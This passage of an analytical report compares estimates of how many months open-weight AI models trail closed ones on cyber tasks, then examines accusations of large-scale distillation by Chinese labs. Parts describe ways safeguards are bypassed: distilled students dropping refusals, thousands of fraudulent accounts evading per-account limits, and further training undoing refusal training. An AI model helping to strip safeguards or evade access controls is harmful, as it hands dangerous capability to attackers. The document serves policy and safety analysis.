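In July 2026, AISI published such a calculation for GLM-5.2, using two kinds of test. The first was 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or solving a cryptography problem. The easiest need a technical background but little security knowledge, and the eight hardest need an expert with at least ten years' experience. The second was AISI's cyber ranges, including "The Last Ones". The table gives both lags, calculated from the release dates listed by Epoch AI.

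| Test | Closed model with similar results | Its release date | Days until GLM-5.2 (16 June 2026) | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 131 | 4.3 months |
| Cyber ranges | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 204 | 6.7 months |

AISI rounds this to four to seven months. It treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them.

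Even a single range can support either figure, depending on where it ends. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 through step 11 of 32 and then stalled. If the range had ended at step 11, the measured lag would have been four months. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next steps or lost track during a long task.

The four-to-seven-month range applies to the best open-weight model of the time, and others were further behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months on the narrow tasks. On "The Last Ones" it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it trailed by at least seven months there.

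### How Epoch AI puts different tests on one scale

AISI could compare these models directly because it gave them the same tests. Comparing models across the whole field is harder because few are tested on every benchmark and older benchmarks become too easy. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The index gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D. It assumes that a model's score follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

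expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope, a, sets how sharply scores rise around that point. Software then estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the recorded scores. This allows comparisons between two models that were never run on the same benchmark, provided that other models' scores link the benchmarks they were run on. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

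The next table applies the formula to three invented benchmarks with a slope of 0.2. It compares a model at 150, like GPT-5, with one at 158, like GPT-5.5.

| Invented benchmark | Difficulty | Score of a model at 150 | Score of a model at 158 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 130 | 98% | 99.6% |
| Medium | 150 | 50% | 83% |
| Hard | 180 | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Only the medium benchmark separates the two models clearly. Someone who looked only at the easy benchmark could conclude that the weaker model had caught up.

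Epoch AI puts every model on one scale, so it can plot one line for the best model at each date and another for the best open-weight model. The horizontal distance between the lines is the lag in months, and the vertical distance is the gap in points. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged 3.5 months since January 2023, which it reported as about three, and that the gap had averaged 7 points. The lag had varied a lot, and in the summer of 2024 Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

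In May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points since the start of the year. This is weak evidence that open-weight models had fallen further behind. The October figure had a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, which includes four, and Epoch AI changed its method between the two estimates. The scores also shift as new results come in. The score for OpenAI's o3 rose from about 144 in the October data to 147 in May, although the model had not changed.

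### When two scores count as equal

Two models rarely get exactly the same score, so every estimate needs a rule for when one has caught up with the other. Epoch AI uses a lenient rule. It draws many random samples from its benchmark results, recalculates the index for each, and counts an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of the samples.

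Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, with a plausible range of 148 to 159. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 153.7, so the two could count as equal under the lenient rule. If Epoch AI had required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag would have been six months, not four.

The size of the gap fits the stricter rule better. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gain of 8 points takes about seven months.

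The measured lag also depends on the starting date. AISI counts from the release of the closed model that GLM-5.2 matched, while Epoch AI's May method counts from the last day on which the best closed model was not significantly better than the open one. If no closed model clearly beat Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow tasks until Mythos Preview arrived on 7 April, Epoch AI's method would give GLM-5.2 a lag of about 70 days on its release date, roughly half of AISI's 131.

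Another difference has the opposite effect. AISI measures the lag on the day an open-weight model comes out, when it is shortest. Epoch AI averages the lag over every day, including the weeks when the best open-weight model is aging and has not been replaced.

### The estimates compared

Epoch AI has also built a version of its index for cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

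Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, measured models' time horizons, meaning the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model completes half the time. Ten security professionals helped the firm estimate how long its 291 tasks would take a person. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* puts the open-weight model's lag behind the frontier at 5.7 months. 4o4 AI identifies that model as Z.ai's GLM-5, released in February 2026.

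An informal comparison of 17 general benchmarks used a simpler method, measuring the time from when a closed model first passed a given score, such as 60%, to when an open-weight model did. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several such scores in September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. In 2026, the lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

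CAISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro in several subjects and found it about eight months behind, according to Signal and Syntax.

| Estimate | Date | Lag in months | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general | October 2025 | about 3 | Average since January 2023 on an index of many benchmarks |
| Epoch AI, general | May 2026 | 4, or 6 under a stricter rule | Daily average since January 2026 on the same index |
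| Barry, cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 | GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's cyber index |
| AISI, cyber | 2025 | 6 to 10 | Internal tests of models released from January to September |
| AISI, cyber | July 2026 | 4 to 7 | GLM-5.2 on narrow tasks and ranges |
| Lyptus Research, cyber | 2026 | 5.7 | GLM-5's time horizon |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks, general | 2026 | 4 to 6 public, 8 to 10 private | Dates on which models first passed set scores |
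| CAISI, general | May 2026 | about 8 | DeepSeek V4-Pro in several subjects |

AISI concludes that the cyber lag has narrowed since 2025, while in the 17-benchmark comparison the general lag has grown since DeepSeek R1. Both could be right, because they cover different skills. AISI's conclusion is plausible but weakly supported. It rests on two models in 2026, one of which was still at least seven months behind on "The Last Ones". Barry's later figure for GLM-5.3 is at the upper end of AISI's range.

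It is also unclear whether open-weight models trail by more or less in cybersecurity than in general. Epoch AI's figures suggest they trail by more, with a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity and four in general. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which performed similarly to the December 2025 model GPT-5.2 overall and to the February 2026 model Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. The lag also varies for other skills, such as working out furniture assembly from photographs, where Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind.

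### Why the estimates differ

Developers can train a model on problems that resemble a public benchmark, which raises its score more than it improves the model's general ability. Epoch AI thinks developers of open-weight models plausibly do this more aggressively, since their models tend to do worse on private tests. If so, the lags measured on public benchmarks are too short. In the 17-benchmark comparison, the lag on private benchmarks is nearly twice the lag on public ones, which suggests how large the error could be.

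Private tests, by contrast, can overstate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run an open-weight model through a hosting company that promises not to store data, rather than through the developer's own service. Some hosts set the model up slightly wrong, which lowers its scores.

Elicitation, the search for the instructions, tools and settings that get the best results from a model, has a similar effect. AISI made no special effort to do this for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. An attacker with one model and one target has more reason to make that effort than a tester with many models.

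Token limits can matter more than any of these. A token limit caps how much text a model can read and write during a task, and so how long it can keep working. When Lyptus Research raised the limit for GPT-5.3-Codex from two million tokens to ten million, the model's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. Lyptus estimates that time horizons have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, the same improvement would take about ten months, which is longer than most of the lags in the table. A comparison that gave one model a higher token limit could therefore eliminate the lag or double it.

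AISI has likewise found that raising the limits changes how fast the frontier appears to move. However, its four-month result for GLM-5.2 seems fairly robust to this change, because GLM-5.2 still matched the same closed models when AISI repeated the comparison with 20 times as many tokens per task and 26 additional tasks.

All these estimates also leave out unreleased models. If a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in September, the public lag is five months, but the company had the capability eight months earlier. Epoch AI lists unreleased models as a reason its own estimate may be too low. Outside researchers may also be unable to test models with restricted releases. In November 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber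 Model*, the model had found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing.

### The price of the same result

By the time an open-weight model catches up with a closed one, it usually costs less to use for the same work. AISI compared costs at the developers' advertised prices on the narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. The range figures are for a run of 100 million tokens.

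| Pair with similar results on narrow tasks | Cost per narrow task | Cost per range run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 and $6.12 | $85 and $46 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 and $0.28 | $85 and $1.19 |

An attacker who waited four months for GLM-5.2 would therefore have paid about 40% of Opus 4.6's price for similar results on these tasks. One who waited five months for V4-Pro would have paid about 2.2% of Opus 4.5's price. The actual cost depends on who hosts the model.

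AISI gave each model the same number of tokens, but an attacker is more likely to have a fixed amount of money. The $85 that pays for one range run with Opus 4.6 would pay for 71 with V4-Pro. The measured lag could be shorter if models were compared at equal cost, at least for tasks where more attempts help.

Most people can't run the largest open-weight models at home. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion parameters and needs a server. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models within a year.

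So a capability may spread in two stages. People who can pay for servers get it after perhaps four to seven months, and people with a good gaming computer get it some months later. The second group is harder to stop because they don't need a hosting company, which could cut off a customer who attacks others. Epoch AI's finding is more than a year old, though, and it concerns general performance, while long cyberattacks may need larger models.

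### A shorter lag with the same gap

A lag in months measures how long open-weight models take to catch up, not how much better closed models are. If closed models improve faster, they can be further ahead in capability even when the lag is shorter.

AISI tracks this speed by the length of the cyber tasks the best models can complete, measured by how long a human expert takes to do them. A task counts only if a model succeeds 80% of the time, according to CyberScoop. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated that the length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024.

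If progress is steady, the best closed model can handle tasks that are longer than the open-weight model's by a factor of

2^(lag / doubling time)

The table combines AISI's lags with its doubling times. It is an illustration, since AISI did not make this calculation itself.

| Lag | Doubling time | Closed model's tasks are longer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 10 months (2025) | 8 months | 1.7 to 2.4 |
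| 4 to 7 months (July 2026) | 4.7 months | 1.8 to 2.8 |
| 6 to 10 months (2025) | 4.7 months | 2.4 to 4.4 |

In the first two rows, the time lag falls by about a third but the capability gap grows slightly. Defenders would have less time to prepare, although the open-weight models available to attackers would be no closer in capability to the best closed models.

The third row shows how much the estimated gap depends on the doubling time. AISI's February estimate covers the period since late 2024, so it may describe 2025 better than the older estimate does. In that case, the gap was larger in 2025 than the first row suggests, and it has since shrunk along with the lag. AISI's figures show that a shorter lag need not mean a smaller gap, but they don't establish whether the gap grew or shrank between 2025 and 2026.

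The same factor can also hide a growing difference in hours. If one model can do two-hour tasks and another can do one-hour tasks, the difference is one hour. If both improve tenfold, the factor is still two, but the difference is ten hours.

By July 2026, the calculation probably understated the gap, because progress had not been steady. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 went well beyond both of AISI's trends, and AISI could not say whether they marked a new, faster trend. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before that jump, but on "The Last Ones" it got less than half as far as the best American models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 could nearly complete the range. "Four to seven months behind" was accurate, but it could easily suggest that GLM-5.2 was almost as good as the best models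 available that summer.

### Whether an open-weight model has matched Mythos Preview

People claimed as early as June that an open-weight model had matched a frontier model. SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that GLM-5.2 performed roughly in the same range as Mythos Preview at detecting certain flaws. The comparison centred on one type of flaw, which lets a user open someone else's records by changing an identifier in a request. Taken at face value, the result implies a lag of 70 days, but such a narrow test can make the lag look shorter than it is. GLM-5.2 was far behind at exploiting flaws, scoring less than half as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.

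GLM-5.3 has a much better claim to matching Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's tests, it built almost as many complete exploits, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote for Anthropic that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, agreed that GLM-5.3 had reached that level. Lambert thinks that warnings about open-weight models have been exaggerated, and so has no obvious reason to overstate what GLM-5.3 can do.

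Whether Barry's estimate fits this view depends on the date Barry counted back from. If it was mid-October, when the estimate came out, GLM-5.3 matched closed models from mid-March to mid-April, around when Mythos Preview launched. If it was August, when GLM-5.3 was announced, the model had only caught up with closed models from January or February.

An open-weight model has matched Mythos Preview at exploiting known browser flaws, but none has publicly matched it at completing a network attack from start to finish. The highest known open-weight result on "The Last Ones" is Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts, fewer than either version of Mythos Preview managed. AISI does not appear to have published a result for GLM-5.3 on that test.

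### What a sudden jump reveals

AISI warned in July that the four-month lag it found did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Past lags were mostly measured during a period of fairly steady progress, when two different explanations would have fit the same numbers.

The same lag can arise in different ways. Suppose closed models gain 2 points a month on some test, and open-weight models are 10 points, or five months, behind. The developers of open-weight models might be reproducing each advance five months after it appears, or they might be making their own steady gains of 2 points a month from a lower starting point.

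Then a new closed model gains 12 points overnight. The other developers will match it in five months if they reproduce advances, but in 11 months if they can only keep up their own pace, because they have 22 points to gain. The time they take to catch up after a sudden jump therefore shows which explanation is closer to the truth.

AISI's range implied that an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between early August and early November. GLM-5.3 came out in August, and the best open-weight score on ExploitBench had more than doubled in about two months. For writing exploits, this fits the first explanation much better than the second. One possible reason is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. But the evidence is one jump on one kind of task, and the answer could be different for long attacks.

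The next jump came in September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench. If the lag is again four to seven months, an open-weight model will match that score between January and April 2027. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI as cautioning that it can't tell from its evidence how the pace will change or when models will reach particular thresholds.

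A long lag could also appear late in the estimates. Calculations that start from a new open-weight model, as AISI's does, cover only capability levels that open-weight models have already reached. If open-weight models took 15 months to match Astra, that lag would not enter such a calculation until December 2027. Epoch AI's daily count would show the lag growing in the meantime.

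## Distillation: how one laboratory learns from another's model

GLM-5.3 quickly matched Claude Mythos Preview, which suggests that Z.ai can reproduce other companies' advances. Distillation is one way to do that. Officials in Washington see distillation as the main reason Chinese models have come so close to American ones, but several people who train models professionally think it matters much less.

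### Collect, filter, train

In distillation, a developer sends many requests to a stronger model, called the teacher, saves the answers, and discards the bad ones. A program can run code against tests or compare a mathematical answer with a known solution, and another model can grade other kinds of answers. The developer then trains its own model, the student, to predict the remaining answers one token at a time.

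Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a small example of distillation in November 2024. According to *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation published by NDTV, they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and produced 10,750 training examples in two languages. They then trained Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-72B on these examples.

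Distillation originally meant something more exact. In the version that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns from the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token. At each position in the text, training reduces

loss = −Σ p(w) log q(w)

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for token w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match.

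Suppose the teacher has written "The function returns a" and gives the next word a 90% probability of being "list", 9% "string" and 1% "tuple". The student learns all three numbers from this one example. The classic method also uses a setting called "temperature" to flatten the probabilities during training, so that unlikely tokens count for more. At a temperature of 2, the three probabilities become roughly 70%, 22% and 7%.

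A closed model's customer normally sees only the token the teacher picked. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the researcher Nathan Lambert explains that the developers' services don't reveal what the classic method needs. If the teacher picked "list", the loss becomes simply

loss = −log q("list")

which pushes the student towards 100% for "list". If the customer could ask thousands of times from the same point, "list" would come back about 90% of the time, and the average of the simple loss would equal the classic one. But long answers rarely pass through the same point twice, so the student usually gets one draw instead of the whole set of probabilities. It generally needs more data to learn the same thing.

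### What the student picks up

DeepSeek tried the text-based method with its own reasoning model, R1, as the teacher. It trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the scores. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition maths) | MATH (maths problems) | GPQA (difficult science) |
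|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but little more than a third of it on AIME. Its GPQA score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Someone who looked only at MATH would greatly overestimate how much of R1's ability the student had kept.

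A student model can easily learn formats and ways of working from its teacher, such as breaking up a problem, checking a step, or calling a tool and using the result. Lambert, writing as natolambert in *How distillation is used today*, says developers use distillation mainly to seed such behaviour early in post-training. The student also picks up the teacher's phrases, which is how he explains Chinese models that call themselves Claude.

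Distillation transfers factual knowledge less well. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch AI treats as distilled versions of larger ones, often do worse on questions that require a lot of recall. Lambert reports that teams building fully open models have struggled to distill from the strongest models, and that a smaller, unexpected model is often a better teacher.

It is less clear whether refusals carry over. Anthropic says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, but gives no measurements. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), the White House said in an April 2026 memo that distillation lets developers deliberately strip out security protocols.

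The training method suggests that whether a student model inherits the original model's refusals depends on which answers its developer collects and keeps. A refusal is text like any other, so the student will learn to refuse if its training set contains enough refusals. But a developer that wants coding skills has little reason to send harmful requests, and may delete any refusals it gets as failed answers. Classifiers, monitoring and bans can't carry over because they are not part of the model.

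Developers can also use distillation to add their own restrictions. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write politically safe alternatives to questions about subjects such as dissidents, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. GLM-5.2 refuses most openly malicious hacking requests. US agencies accuse its developer, Z.ai, of distillation, but outsiders can't tell whether GLM-5.2 learned those refusals from a teacher model or Z.ai added them.

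### The accusations

OpenAI sent a memo about DeepSeek to a US House committee on 12 February 2026. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* quotes OpenAI as saying that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from, and that the employees had written code to collect outputs automatically.

Eleven days later, Anthropic publicly accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using a total of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* describes a June letter to US senators in which Anthropic made a larger accusation against Alibaba.

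| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Software engineering, multi-step tasks |

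The Alibaba campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June and used almost 25,000 accounts. It averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only 26 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. If Anthropic banned accounts along the way, each account would have handled more exchanges a day while it was active. Even so, with averages this low, a limit on individual accounts would catch little.

Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other firms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

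On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory that named these four companies, Z.ai and StepFun. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the companies build models. They said Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-year. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies said Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including Claude Fable 5.

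The advisory says the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the distillation campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the advisory presents no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated them.

The advisory links DeepSeek's R1 and V3 to teacher models that include Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, but those two came out months after the original R1 and V3, so they can only have helped train later versions. The agencies also call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But that figure describes the original V3 of December 2024, and only data collected before then could have added to its cost.

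None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory. Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesman, called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. The embassy had dismissed the White House memo in April as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, in remarks translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

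Chinese officials were less categorical in private. A US official told Reuters that they defended distillation as a standard technique at talks in Chengdu in July and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments.

They are right that the technique is standard. American laboratories routinely distil their own models, and the practice is not illegal in itself. The complaint is that these companies used false accounts and broke terms that restrict using a model's output to build a competitor.

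### How much it helped

There is good evidence that distillation happened. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found researchers openly describing how they trained on American models' answers. These published descriptions are hard to reconcile with the ministry's blanket denial, but they don't prove the claims about secret accounts. The main public evidence for those claims comes from the American companies and agencies, which are not fully independent sources, since the advisory repeats Anthropic's detail about MiniMax's 24-hour switch.

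It is much harder to tell how much the students gained. Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. The developers of Olmo 3, a fully open model, used about 20 billion tokens at the training stage where such data would be used. MiniMax therefore had enough to improve a model meaningfully. Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. At the same assumed length, they would total 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, not far below what R1's students needed, but grading answers probably takes far fewer tokens than writing code.

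In July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Because Fable was suspended in June, it had been on sale for only about 18 days when Moonshot launched K3. Lambert thinks Fable probably had no effect on K3, or on GLM-5.2, which came out a week after Fable's launch. Both claims could be true, since Moonshot may have collected Fable's answers too late for them to affect K3.

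The main technical reason for doubt is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that must pass tests, and training makes its successful methods more likely. The attempts have to come mainly from the model itself, so a laboratory can't replace them with a teacher's answers. Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that the big gains in capability now come from reinforcement learning, and that distillation mostly supplies a starting point.

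A model's starting point can greatly affect how much it learns by trial and error. Suppose a model solves one kind of task once in 10,000 attempts and gets 100 attempts at each task. It will succeed at least once on only about 1% of the tasks and learn nothing from the others. If distilled examples raise its success rate to one in 50, it will succeed at least once on about 87%.

Beren, who also trains models by distillation, replies that laboratories rarely get stuck there. DeepSeek trained one early reasoning model entirely by reinforcement learning, without examples from a teacher model, though the result was less efficient and somewhat erratic. Beren thinks the harder problems are building varied tasks that a model can't cheat on and checking the results reliably.

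But distillation may help with those problems too. Anthropic says some of the companies used Claude to write tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, and that DeepSeek used it as a grader. Lambert doubts the grading contributed much, because grading is messy and DeepSeek had few samples. Neither he nor Beren responds as directly to the claim about tasks, which is the best reason to think they may underrate distillation.

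In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI tentatively concluded that distillation could reduce the compute a laboratory needs severalfold, but probably not enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

The evidence behind that estimate is thin. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its method. People preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time, though the mini model does much worse on some tests. Epoch AI expects larger savings when a developer wants only a narrow skill. That is less reassuring for containment, because a model for hacking does not need to be good at everything else.

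### Other ways to catch up

A laboratory can also learn from published research, or just from the news that something is possible. Within seven months of the debut of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a system that came fairly close to it. DeepMind had not yet published the details. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other laboratories had their own within months. Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic did it in about two weeks.

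SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and close the gap. Distillation speeds up this cycle but isn't essential to it. Reproducing an advance still takes work. MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they presumably wouldn't do if they could copy a finished recipe.

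Staff who move between companies carry knowledge in both directions. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for living costs, so they can probably attract as much expertise as they lose.

Better algorithms help everyone too, so Epoch AI doubts that they can close a gap between rich and poor laboratories. Some also work better at larger scale, which favours the rich. This is a good argument about who leads, but it matters less for the lag behind the leader because, as Toner points out, matching a fixed level of performance keeps getting cheaper.

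American companies are building far larger data centres than Chinese companies, and export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy. Smuggling chips and renting them abroad narrow the gap in computing power, and Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had access to restricted Nvidia chips. Lambert describes distillation as a substitute for chips, because a laboratory that pays for a teacher's answers is in effect using the teacher's computers. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

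### Kimi K3's uneven scores

Kimi K3 did well on general tests but built no complete exploit in the tests by AISI and CAISI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the difference. If Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers about programming and multi-step tasks, K3 would have learned those skills but little about advanced hacking, because Anthropic's classifiers would have kept most answers on that subject out of the data.

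If so, a guardrail protects a dangerous skill from copying as well as from direct misuse. The explanation fits K3's results. K3 did better at moving through a simulated network, which draws on general skill with tools, than at finishing exploits.

This explanation fits Z.ai's models poorly. The advisory says Z.ai distilled GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so its models should also be weaker at hacking than at other work. Yet in CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 trailed by less in cybersecurity than overall, and GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on exploits a month after K3's launch. Perhaps Z.ai trained heavily on exploits and Moonshot did not. Exploits suit reinforcement learning because a program can check whether one works. Hacking skill can also grow out of general coding ability, as Anthropic says it did in Mythos Preview, and no classifier can prevent a model from learning it that way without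 blocking ordinary programming.

### If distillation stopped

The competing explanations make different predictions about what would happen to the lag.

| Main reason laboratories catch up | Likely effect of stopping distillation |
|---|---|
| Copying the newest closed models | The lag grows and stays longer |
| Distillation as a cheap starting point | The next models come late, then the lag shrinks again as laboratories find other data |
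| Published research, or knowing that a result is possible | Little change unless laboratories publish and reveal less |
| Staff who move | Little change |
| Better algorithms | Little change, since matching an old level keeps getting cheaper |
| Access to chips | A longer lag where distillation was replacing chips; after that, it follows the gap in compute |

A rough calculation puts months on the compute argument. Suppose one laboratory has a tenth of the leader's compute, and that better chips, budgets and algorithms together let every laboratory do ten times as much each year. The follower then reaches each level 12 months after the leader. If distillation cuts the compute it needs by a factor of three, its remaining disadvantage is about 3.3 and the lag is about six months:

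lag in months = 12 × log₁₀(compute disadvantage ÷ saving from distillation)

In this example, stopping distillation would double the lag, even though distillation made up for only part of the difference in compute. The lag would shrink again only if the follower found another source of data or more chips.

Beren expects Chinese laboratories to find a substitute for distillation if a crackdown blocks it. American laboratories pay companies such as Scale and Mercor for worked answers written by human experts, and China has plenty of experts who could do the same work. Its laboratories prefer distillation because it is much cheaper. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories and milder for large technology companies with their own data. Kratsios is more optimistic about a crackdown. He argued in April that distilled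 capabilities may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

Mythos Preview comes closest to a real test. Because Anthropic restricted access to it, Z.ai almost certainly couldn't train on its answers in bulk, yet GLM-5.3 caught up after about the usual lag. Z.ai therefore did not need bulk training on Mythos Preview's answers to catch up. But it may have learned a lot from weaker models that were on sale, so the case shows the limits of withholding one model but not what would happen if all distillation stopped.

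### Defences and their costs

Developers can hide a model's reasoning and show only its conclusions, which keeps the most useful training text from a student model. Lambert thinks fear of distillation is probably why Google stopped showing Gemini's reasoning. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for users to see how the model reached an answer, and it deprives researchers of material. Some prominent early work on reasoning relied on Gemini's. It isn't a complete defence, because distillers have tried to get models to reconstruct their reasoning afterwards.

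Developers also look for signs of coordinated use across many accounts, such as shared payment details, matching timing and thousands of variations on one request. A large company that runs the same analysis on every customer file, or a researcher testing a model on a benchmark, can produce a similar pattern. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because distillers exploited those routes most. Honest students, researchers and founders now also face stricter checks before they get access.

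The agencies' most contentious recommendation is to give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. A distiller who knew about the change would switch accounts. But The Next Web points out that a customer suspected by mistake would also get worse answers and have no way of knowing. If the company blocked that customer instead, they could at least complain. The advisory says companies should tell legitimate safety researchers about such changes, though companies would first have to identify those researchers.

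None of these measures is likely to stop a determined laboratory. Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests. Companies could find such networks faster by sharing what they see, but SecureWorld notes that competing laboratories have no established system for doing this at the scale the advisory asks. A developer could also stop selling API access and offer its models only inside its own products. Lambert expects no leading laboratory to do that soon, because too many customers build on that access.

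Even a perfect defence against distillation would protect only closed models. A laboratory can run an open-weight model on its own machines, where it can see the model's reasoning and full output probabilities, so it can still use the classic method of training a new model on those probabilities.

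## Whether safeguards can survive release: experiments with open weights and biology

A safeguard can survive the release of an open-weight model only if it is built into the weights. Refusal training changes the weights, but a small amount of further training can undo it. Researchers have therefore tried leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model's training.

They do this by filtering documents on a hazardous subject out of the data for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training.

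### Leaving the knowledge out

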